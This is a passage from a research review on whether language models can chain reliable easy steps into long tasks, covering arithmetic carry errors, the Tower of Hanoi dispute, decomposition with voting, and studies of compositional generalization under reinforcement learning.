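- In a **carry slip**, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so a carry slip gives an answer in the twenties.

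Carrying mistakes and misaligned numbers together explain 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made carrying mistakes, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

The carry slips suggest a method other than column addition, though the mistakes look like those of a careless person doing it. Someone who adds from right to left can tell a column total of 9 from one of 10 as easily as 4 from 5. Bolton and colleagues describe an explanation that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2026, in which the model estimates the carry from all the digits to the right. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 252, the tens contribute 9/10 and the units 9/100, for a total of 0.99, which rounds down to no carry. For 147 + 253, the total is exactly 1, which gives a carry, so a little noise in the estimate is enough to confuse the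 two cases.

Multiplication by small models does not fit this account. When Bolton and colleagues tested the account on Qwen3.5-2B's errors in two-digit multiplication, it fit them worse than a flat line did. Carrying still seems to matter in the longest products, where 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one.

Misalignment depends partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with any remaining one or two at the end, and it was significantly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. Claude and GPT-4o, which seem to group digits in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models receive one digit at a time and usually shifted a number by one place. Because of such effects, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter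 ones, which can't happen if each extra digit only adds another chance of error.

To test whether carry slips are independent, Bie and colleagues selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 columns where a carry slip was possible. If a model slips independently at each of these columns with probability p, it should get exactly i of them right before its first slip with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The models' errors often followed this pattern closely, especially those of Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to slip at the last of the 15 columns.

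*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on tasks that repeat one operation: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, addition, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics using a small fixed table. As the tasks got longer, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for a while and then fell much faster than (1 − e)ⁿ does. The researchers could reject a constant, independent error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task.

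Their preferred formula for accuracy at length N is

exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

where β₀ is the initial error rate and α is how much the rate grows with each extra item. Suppose β₀ is 0.001. With no growth, accuracy would be 95% at 50 items and 90% at 100. If the rate grows by 5% per item, accuracy is 58% at 50 items and practically zero at 100. Other formulas with a similar cliff fitted the data equally well or better, so the finding is the cliff itself, not this particular equation. The models also received ten problems per prompt, which may have made long strings harder to keep apart.

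Hou and colleagues infer that mistakes at different steps influence one another, but accuracy could also drop suddenly if the error rate were higher at every step of a long problem, for example because the model loses track of its position more often. This would reconcile their findings with those of Bie and colleagues, who tested only carry slips, on sums with a fixed number of risky columns. Slips could be independent within a 75-digit sum and still be more frequent there than in a 20-digit one.

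### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument that reasoning models reason badly came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
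- **Checkers Jumping**: swap a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping forwards. With N pieces of each colour, this takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**: ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks.

The researchers mainly compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that use long reasoning with versions that don't. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, reasoning helped. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well under their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried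 it.

On the Tower of Hanoi, a collapse is partly what steady slips would produce, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. With a constant error rate of 0.5% per move, the chance of a perfect solution would be:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

However, the positions of the mistakes do not fit a constant error rate per move. With eight disks, models typically went wrong at around move 40. A rate that high would also ruin about half of all 31-move solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. It also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. As in the tests by Hou and colleagues, the error rate seems to rise with the size of the problem.

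Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiments. It makes three main objections:

1. **Output length.** Writing out a long list of moves can exceed a model's limit, and models sometimes stop early on purpose. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
2. **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the evaluation counted those cases as failures.
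3. **Answers as code.** Four models, asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, answered with very high accuracy.

The impossible puzzles were a clear mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues now use only cases with fewer than six pairs. They note that accuracy had already mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. The length objection is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move comes early in the solution, long before a model reaches the token limit.

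The models' success with code, which rests on few trials, shows that they can state the method. It is much weaker evidence that they could carry it out or that they worked it out themselves, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are very common in training text.

Shojaee and colleagues also address the objection that random sampling causes the collapse. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a longer list of moves has more chances to include an unlucky pick. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they reran it with the randomness turned off. On the Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, whereas with sampling it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not a build-up of small errors, because a model without randomness can still make errors if it consistently ranks a wrong move highest in certain positions.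 Sampling would then help, since it sometimes picks the right move instead.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks on and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

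The researchers conclude that output length was not the whole problem and that the model has a deeper weakness. Each answer was short, so the first conclusion follows, but the second does not, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right and small errors had just as many chances to build up.

River Crossing gives better evidence on reasoning. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a much smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions. Accumulated small errors can't explain that difference, because the harder puzzle takes fewer moves, so the model had trouble finding a solution rather than carrying one out. Both explanations therefore account for some of these failures, since the Tower of Hanoi mostly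 tests execution and the tightest River Crossing puzzles test search.

### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by removing the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "river" is −8, the total is 14 after "table" and 6 after "river".

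Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy soon dropped. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per step. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge and even the small models could do a single step.

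The error rate also rose over time. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, small models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. All the models, large and small, got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue a text plausibly will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

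Self-conditioning can't explain why perfect runs are rare, though. It makes further mistakes more likely only after the model has made one, and by then the run is no longer perfect. Perfect runs end sooner because the error rate rises even when the history contains no mistakes.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may ignore their earlier answers because they work through each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models without this training, while asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

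The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one per 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models often fail long tasks because they make mistakes in execution, so such a failure doesn't prove that a model can't reason. They add that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on real long tasks.

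A later study, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), suggests that models are especially weak at keeping track of their progress. Qwen3 models updated a written counter at every step while the researchers inserted irrelevant blocks of text. The insertions caused far more errors in the counter than in the work on the current step. This resembles the misaligned additions, where a model adds digits correctly but in the wrong places.

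### Why written steps help

In one pass through the network, a model with 50 layers can do at most 50 rounds of computation that each build on the previous one. Some long tasks need far fewer rounds than they have steps. For example, a network could add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Other tasks have no such shortcut. A chain of thought allows as many dependent steps as the model has room to write, because each token it writes feeds into the next pass.

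*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* proves that a transformer with the right parameters can imitate any Turing machine, a simple idealized computer that can run any algorithm, by writing out its steps. Each step gets one token, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, and the total number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps. Longer computations need a larger transformer, but its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

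The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, as Bai's failed multiplication model illustrates. The paper therefore adds an experiment in which small transformers learned to imitate a systematic search for Sudoku solutions. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before it reached that length, while an eight-layer model performed well. Storing the internal numbers more precisely made no difference.

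A larger model learned to stop regularly, summarize the state of the search and continue from the summary alone. It trained only on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens of ordinary working, but it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each take between one and nine million tokens. If any mistake were fatal, its error rate would have to be below one in ten million tokens. So although (1 − e)ⁿ approaches zero as n grows, training can make e small enough for a model to usually succeed over millions of tokens, at least on a task where every stretch of work looks like the ones in training.

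Of the fixes that apply while a model is answering, chain of thought comes closest to repairing the model's own ability to combine steps. The model still chooses and carries out each step, using the text as memory. But chain of thought does not make the steps reliable, and the reasoning models in Apple's study still collapsed in accuracy, though at higher difficulty than the other models.

### Running code

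Letting a model run code almost eliminates execution errors. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly on longer additions. It usually wrote a few lines of Python to compute the sum. It made mistakes only when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

When a model can run code, it writes a program of perhaps ten lines and a conventional computer performs the thousands of steps, so the computer does the composition instead of the model. Shojaee and colleagues banned tools for this reason, comparing them to software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Using tools is fine for someone who only wants the right answer, but it matters for the easy-to-hard argument because a correct sum from Python is no evidence that the model can combine easy steps into hard ones.

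Writing the program can itself require composition, because a model facing an unfamiliar problem has to work out which operations to use and in what order. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools are a fair test when no ready-made code exists. Long addition and the Tower of Hanoi are poor examples of this, since their programs are short and well known.

### Splitting the work into checked steps

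Another approach has each run of the model handle only one step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson and colleagues, describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led all the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that suggested something had gone wrong.

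This result is strong evidence against the view that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because they can't do the individual steps. Voting works because the error rate on a single move is low. If a model is wrong 8% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three votes is wrong less than 2% of the time, and more votes reduce that further. But if the model is wrong 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding votes raises the error rate further.

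Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that errors in Checkers Jumping are often concentrated in a few moves. They put the best strategy in the prompt and gave the model only the current position at each step. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini did not exceed 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping with 12 or more pieces of each colour, it was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 pieces of each colour.

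The model usually chose the right move and then wrote the new position incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to drop a piece when copying a long row of identical red pieces, while GPT-5.2 added a blue one. The difficult moves differed between models, so the difficulty came more from each model's quirks than from the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might help but have not tested this.

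A run that sees only the current position can't detect that an earlier run lost a piece, so one mistake ruins everything after it. They call this a no-recovery bottleneck. In the terms of *Faith and Fate*, isolating each run completely prevents the model from copying its earlier mistakes but leaves it almost no chance of recovering from them.

LEAD keeps the separate steps but lets the model look ahead:

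1. The model predicts the next step several times. If all the predictions agree, the system accepts the step.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The system discards any prediction that contradicts the steps it has already accepted.
4. The remaining predictions vote on the next step until one option leads by three.

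Looking ahead helps because a mistake can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and because a model can find a hard move easier when it starts a few moves before it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

With 11, 12 and 13 pieces of each colour, o4-mini solved 76%, 16% and 0% of the puzzles using votes on isolated steps, and 100%, 56% and 76% using LEAD. But at 13 pieces, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for isolated voting. GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million tokens for a puzzle with 323 moves. LEAD also accepts a step without further checks whenever the first predictions agree, so it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

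All of these systems move much of the composition out of the model. A person divides the task into steps, the model carries out each step, and a program passes each result to the next run and counts the votes. LEAD leaves slightly more of the composition to the model, which has to connect eight moves at a time, and LEAD's success shows that some memory of the surrounding steps is useful. For the easy-to-hard argument, these systems show that reliable easy steps can add up to a reliable long solution if someone already knows how to divide the problem, but not that a model trained on the easy steps will learn to divide it.

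### Can models recover from their mistakes?

On less orderly tasks, nobody can list the steps in advance, so a model has to notice and repair its own mistakes. The organization METR measures how long a task models can complete, and it attributes most of the growth in that length to better reliability and error recovery, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures by AI agents. If this is right, Dziri and colleagues' 2023 assumption that models have only a small chance of recovering from an error has become less realistic.

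Models are still uneven at recovering from their mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix a mistake when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same mistake in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3%. This suggests that the models often can find the mistake but don't use that ability, which is a different problem from not understanding the task.

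Recent agents still lose accuracy as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The drop was smallest when the same model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can also affect performance. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which grades agents on 77 long computer tasks, finds that many models complete large parts of a task without finishing it.

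In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a study of long data analyses, problems specific to long tasks caused 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and up to 69% of other models'. The most common of these was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result. Dziri and colleagues called such steps propagation errors, and a model can make them even when it combines steps properly.

Finding the original mistake is hard even for a separate model that reads the whole record. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models on this. Two of the largest open ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, identified the exact step in only 17.9% and 19.1% of software engineering cases, and the longest records were the hardest. Judging whether a record contained any mistake was far easier. A system that can reliably judge whole answers can therefore often discard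 a bad solution and try again, even when it can't repair it.

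## Do skills learned separately combine when a problem needs both?

A model that fails a 50-digit addition may have lost track of which digit it was on, made an error in one of many steps, or never learned the procedure. A more direct test of composition uses short problems, which avoids most of this uncertainty. Researchers train a model on two skills separately until it is good at both, then give it problems that need both. If the model gets each skill right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve about 90% of the problems that use each skill once. If it solves only 20%, it has trouble combining them.

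An atomic task needs one application of a skill, and a compound task needs several that depend on one another. Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning on atomic tasks hardly helps with compound ones, while others have found that it teaches models to combine skills in new ways. These findings differ mostly because some of the training included compound tasks and some did not.

### Single operations and sequences of operations

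He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their tasks involve data structures such as lists and trees, which are standard ways for programs to organize data. Each structure has exact rules for inserting and deleting items, so a program can check every answer.

In an atomic task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a compound task, it might have to make that insertion, then delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. The deletion gives [2, 4, 3] and the second insertion gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Only this final list counts as the answer.

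The researchers trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-4B on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of training steps. Both copies could reason in writing, and both earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Training problems had a length of 5 to 10, which means the number of items at the start and, in compound tasks, also the number of operations. Test problems went up to 30. The compound tasks came in three levels:

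1. **One skill repeated.** The model makes a series of insertions.
2. **Two skills alternating.** The model makes insertions and deletions in random order.
3. **Branches that merge.** The model builds a segment tree. It splits a list in half again and again until it reaches single numbers, then works back up, merging the results for each pair of halves.

One result the model needs at the third level is the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. For [−1, 3, 4, −2], the best run in the left half is 3 and the best in the right half is 4, but the run 3, 4 crosses the middle and sums to 7. To find it, the model has to combine results it computed at different times.

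Atomic training transferred poorly at every level. It gave only marginal gains on repeated insertions and little or no gain on mixed insertions and deletions. On segment trees, every version of the model was close to perfect at single operations, even before training. But as the trees grew, the copy trained on atomic tasks quickly fell to near-zero accuracy on whole trees. The copy trained on compound tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply. It usually matched or beat the other copy on atomic tasks too. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested on the second level.

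One half of the asymmetry is unsurprising, because the copy with compound training also practised the atomic skill whenever it worked through a series of insertions. It got more practice from the same number of training steps, since each compound problem contained 5 to 10 operations and each atomic problem only one. This extra practice may explain part of the gap at the first two levels.

Extra practice is a less likely explanation for the segment tree results, since the model could already do the single operations. But "close to perfect" accuracy on each operation may still be too low to build a whole tree. The researchers count 47 operations for a tree of 10 numbers and 147 for a tree of 30. A model with 99% accuracy per operation would build 62% of the smaller trees and 23% of the larger ones without a mistake. At 95%, it would build only 9% of the smaller ones. Accumulated errors could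 therefore explain much of the collapse, even in a model that knows how to combine the operations.

Compound training still helped when the researchers changed the shape of the trees. But gains were small on tasks that needed a new skill, such as sorting points by two coordinates instead of one, and modest when a story about clinic appointments replaced the formal description of a tree.

He et al. also ran a small pilot on tool use, in which the model had to turn a request into calls to software functions. Training on 300 requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, while training on 300 requests that needed several calls worked for both. The pilot is weak evidence on its own, but it makes it less likely that the asymmetry is specific to data structures.

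### What accuracy on single steps can guarantee

He and colleagues prove a limit on how often a model can fail a compound task, given its error rate on atomic ones:

P(failure on compound task) ≤ C × (atomic error rate)

C is a coverage factor that measures how well the atomic training matches the situations in a compound task. Each situation has a ratio, which is the expected number of times a correct solution passes through it divided by its share of the atomic training. C is the largest of these ratios.

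Suppose the compound task is to start with an empty list and insert 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. A correct solution passes through each of four situations once. The table shows two possible mixes of atomic training.

| Situation | Even mix | Uneven mix |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 1 into [] | 25% | 33% |
| Insert 2 into [1] | 25% | 33% |
| Insert 3 into [1, 2] | 25% | 33% |
| Insert 4 into [1, 2, 3] | 25% | 1% |
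| Coverage factor C | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | 1 / 0.01 = 100 |

Suppose a model always gets the last insertion wrong and the others right, so it fails the compound task every time. With the even mix, its atomic error rate is 25%, and the limit on compound failure is 4 × 25% = 100%. With the uneven mix, its atomic error rate is only 1%, but the limit is still 100 × 1% = 100%. The model could therefore score 99% on a test of single insertions drawn from the uneven mix and 0% on the compound task.

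C is at least the number of steps. A correct solution with n steps passes through n situations, while the training shares add up to 1, so at least one ratio of visits to training share must be n or more. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to the length of the task even with ideal training data, which matches how small errors add up over long problems. Poor coverage weakens it further.

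The limit describes the worst case and does not predict that a model will fail. It is also too generous, because the proof assumes that a model is no more likely to get a step wrong inside a long problem than when that step is given alone. Hou et al. and Sinha et al. found that error rates rise as tasks get longer.

In a branching task, two branches can be ready at once, and the model has to choose which to work on next. No amount of atomic training can teach this choice, because atomic tasks never include it. In this case C is undefined, and the limit doesn't predict how well the model will do.

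If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 90% of compound tasks must get at least 90% of the first steps right, however many steps follow. Good performance on compound tasks therefore guarantees good performance on atomic tasks that resemble those first steps.

The proof shows a weakness in the easy-to-hard argument. A model can make almost no errors when tested on thousands of easy steps, but the hard problem may involve situations that are rare or absent among those steps.

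### OMEGA: combining mathematical skills

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on mathematics. They wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem, about as hard as those in a demanding American school competition. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem.

The first kind of test problem was a larger version of the training problems. Training on the two easiest levels of logic grid puzzles raised accuracy from about 30%, by 61 percentage points on those levels and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

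The second kind of problem combined two skills that the model had practised separately. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills to more than 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by a few percentage points or not at all. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers swapped in other skills.

Problems of the third kind looked familiar but needed a different strategy, and accuracy on most of them stayed near zero. Training sometimes made accuracy on them worse. For example, it raised accuracy on ordinary matrix rank problems by 56 points, but lowered it from 70% to 40% on those where the usual method works badly.

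Many of the problems that test combined skills need more than the two skills the model practised, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem against claim C, that a model which can do the steps will also succeed on new combinations. One problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The model had practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the real roots of polynomials. The polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. That factor has no real roots, so finding the real roots of both polynomials does not reveal it. The solver also has to realize that a method for whole numbers, such as repeated division with remainders, works for polynomials.

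Sun, Hu and colleagues deliberately chose problems that require a synthesis of skills, excluding those a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. Their results are good evidence that training on separate skills does not produce the insight these problems require, but weaker evidence about applying those skills one after the other. The model also had not mastered every skill. In one pair, its accuracy on counting letter patterns rose only from 6% to 22%, so a low score on the combined problems would be unsurprising.

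### When reinforcement learning does teach composition

The best-known positive result comes from simpler material, functions that change strings of letters. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) taught a model these functions. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, then f turns "cat" into "tac", and g(f(cat)) is "ttaacc". The model first learned each function on its own through ordinary next-token training. It then practiced through reinforcement learning on either more problems with one function or problems with two nested functions.

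Practice on two nested functions raised accuracy on three nested functions from near zero to about 30%, and accuracy on four reached about 15%. Practice on single functions alone raised accuracy on three by less than one percentage point. The skill of combining functions carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's atomic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

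In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model learns to combine skills if its training tasks require it. They attribute OMEGA's negative result to the lack of compound problems in its training. That is probably part of the explanation, but their tests only required the model to apply one function after another, and OMEGA's problems were designed to exclude that kind of composition.

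Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used the same kind of string functions but never trained their model on single functions. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to three-function problems, then trained it on three-function problems with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points on single functions and by about 40 points on average on unseen combinations of two to eight functions.

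Kong and colleagues compared atomic and compound practice by giving the same fine-tuned model 300 steps of one or the other. On new problems with four functions, the model got 4.8% right before this practice, 14.8% after atomic practice, and 42.6% after compound practice.

In another experiment, they removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data, and accuracy on problems that used those functions fell. Putting the functions back as isolated problems did little for accuracy on longer combinations, but putting them back inside nested problems restored much of the lost accuracy. This agrees closely with He and colleagues' results and makes differences in the amount of practice a less convincing explanation for the asymmetry in those results.

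### How much compound training does a model need?

Two further studies seem to conflict on whether a model needs examples that combine skills before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments on chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first been fine-tuned on some chains of two. Without those two-problem chains, reinforcement learning did not improve the model, even though it could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges a tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had learned only single functions before reinforcement learning.

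The length of the practice problems may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only on problems it sometimes solves. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a batch of five attempts contains at least one success 41% of the time. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, only 0.5% of batches contain a success, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. Yuan's model practised on chains of two functions, which a model is much more likely to solve by luck than chains of three to five. Kong and colleagues' theory similarly requires that the model already take the useful step in some of its attempts.

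Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that combine facts from training with facts in the prompt. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is and what the partner does from invented biographies in its training data.

A small model fine-tuned on the two skills separately did poorly on mixed questions, which need both. It got 35% right when the sequence of relations (such as "chief editor, business partner, occupation") was familiar, and 28% when it was new. Reinforcement learning on a further 12,800 mixed questions nearly doubled its accuracy, and even 50 helped significantly. Models that had learned only one of the two skills gained much less.

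Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find with enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving the models up to 512 attempts per question. The model with both skills stayed well ahead of its earlier version, which suggests it had learned something new.

The paper recommends teaching atomic skills first and warns that direct fine-tuning on mixed questions leads to memorization. It cites a fall in accuracy from 90% on familiar sequences to 18% on the hardest test, which used relations that had never appeared in a training question. But direct fine-tuning reached 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, which is the test of composition. The "atomic" skills also required chaining, since questions about remembered facts and questions about the prompt both linked two to five facts. This practice before the model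 saw any mixed questions may be why so few mixed examples were enough.

The table compares these studies by what the models practised.

| Study | Compound tasks in the added training | Compound test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, atomic copy | None | Sequences of operations and segment trees | Little or no gain |
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | None | Problems that fuse two skills | Mostly little or no gain |
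| Yuan and colleagues | Two nested functions | Three functions | Near zero to about 30% |
| Kong and colleagues | Three nested functions | Four functions | 4.8% to 42.6% |
| *Select and Improve* | Chains of three to five, with or without earlier chains of two | Chains of three to five | Large gain with chains of two, none without |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mixed questions | New sequences of relations | Accuracy nearly doubled |

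Every clear success involved training on compound problems, so none shows that a model can learn to combine skills from separate practice alone. The models in both studies without such training gained little. Exoo and colleagues' transformer also needed some two-variable sums in its training to add two variables reliably.

This partly supports the easy-to-hard argument. Two-step problems are still easy enough for people to check, so a developer can include them in the training data. The model can then solve longer chains, though its accuracy falls as they grow. But the argument needs a stronger version of premise 1, that people can check small combinations as well as single steps. Contested moral questions are a harder case because, on Dancy's view, the difficulty arises when familiar considerations combine and change one another's force.

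Compound training also works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a method that joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Training on such pairs improved accuracy on chains of three:

| Model size | Ordinary training | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
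| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models could already solve many chains without this training, perhaps because ordinary mathematics problems often have several steps. The gains could also come from solving the individual parts more accurately, rather than from better composition. If errors are independent, raising accuracy on each part from 74% to 89% raises accuracy on three-part chains from about 40% to about 70%. The smallest model may have improved this way because training on pairs gave it better practice at the individual problems.

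### Which combinations must the training cover?

Training data cannot include every combination of skills, because 100 skills form 10,000 ordered pairs and a million ordered triples. A model therefore has to generalize from the combinations it was trained on to the rest, and how well it does this depends partly on the structure of the problem.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the structure of a solution from its length using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 10, one solution is (2 + 3) × (7 − 5), which has one operation on each side of the multiplication sign. Another is 2 × (3 + (7 − 5)), which has both on the right. The two solutions have the same length, three operations, but different structures.

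After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and use arrangements it had not seen. It learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right, even compared with other arrangements of the same depth. This is likely because a model writing from left to right has to write "2 ×" before it has worked out that the rest can make 5. Accumulated errors would not explain a difference between arrangements of the same depth and length, so the arrangement itself seems to matter here.

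In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) examined which sequences of functions a model must be trained on to handle new ones. They trained small transformers on sequences of six functions, such as sorting a string or moving each letter one place along the alphabet, and tested them on new sequences. Some models wrote out the result of every step, while others gave only the final answer.

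Both kinds of model became steadily less accurate as the positions of functions in the test sequences became less like those in training. If a function never came first in training, a model was more likely to fail when that function came first in a test. Models could also fail when pairs of neighbouring functions were missing from training, although with the simplest set of functions they were fairly robust to some pairs appearing more often than others, unless some were almost entirely missing. When training covered positions and pairs well, models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, but much less reliable on sequences of very different lengths.

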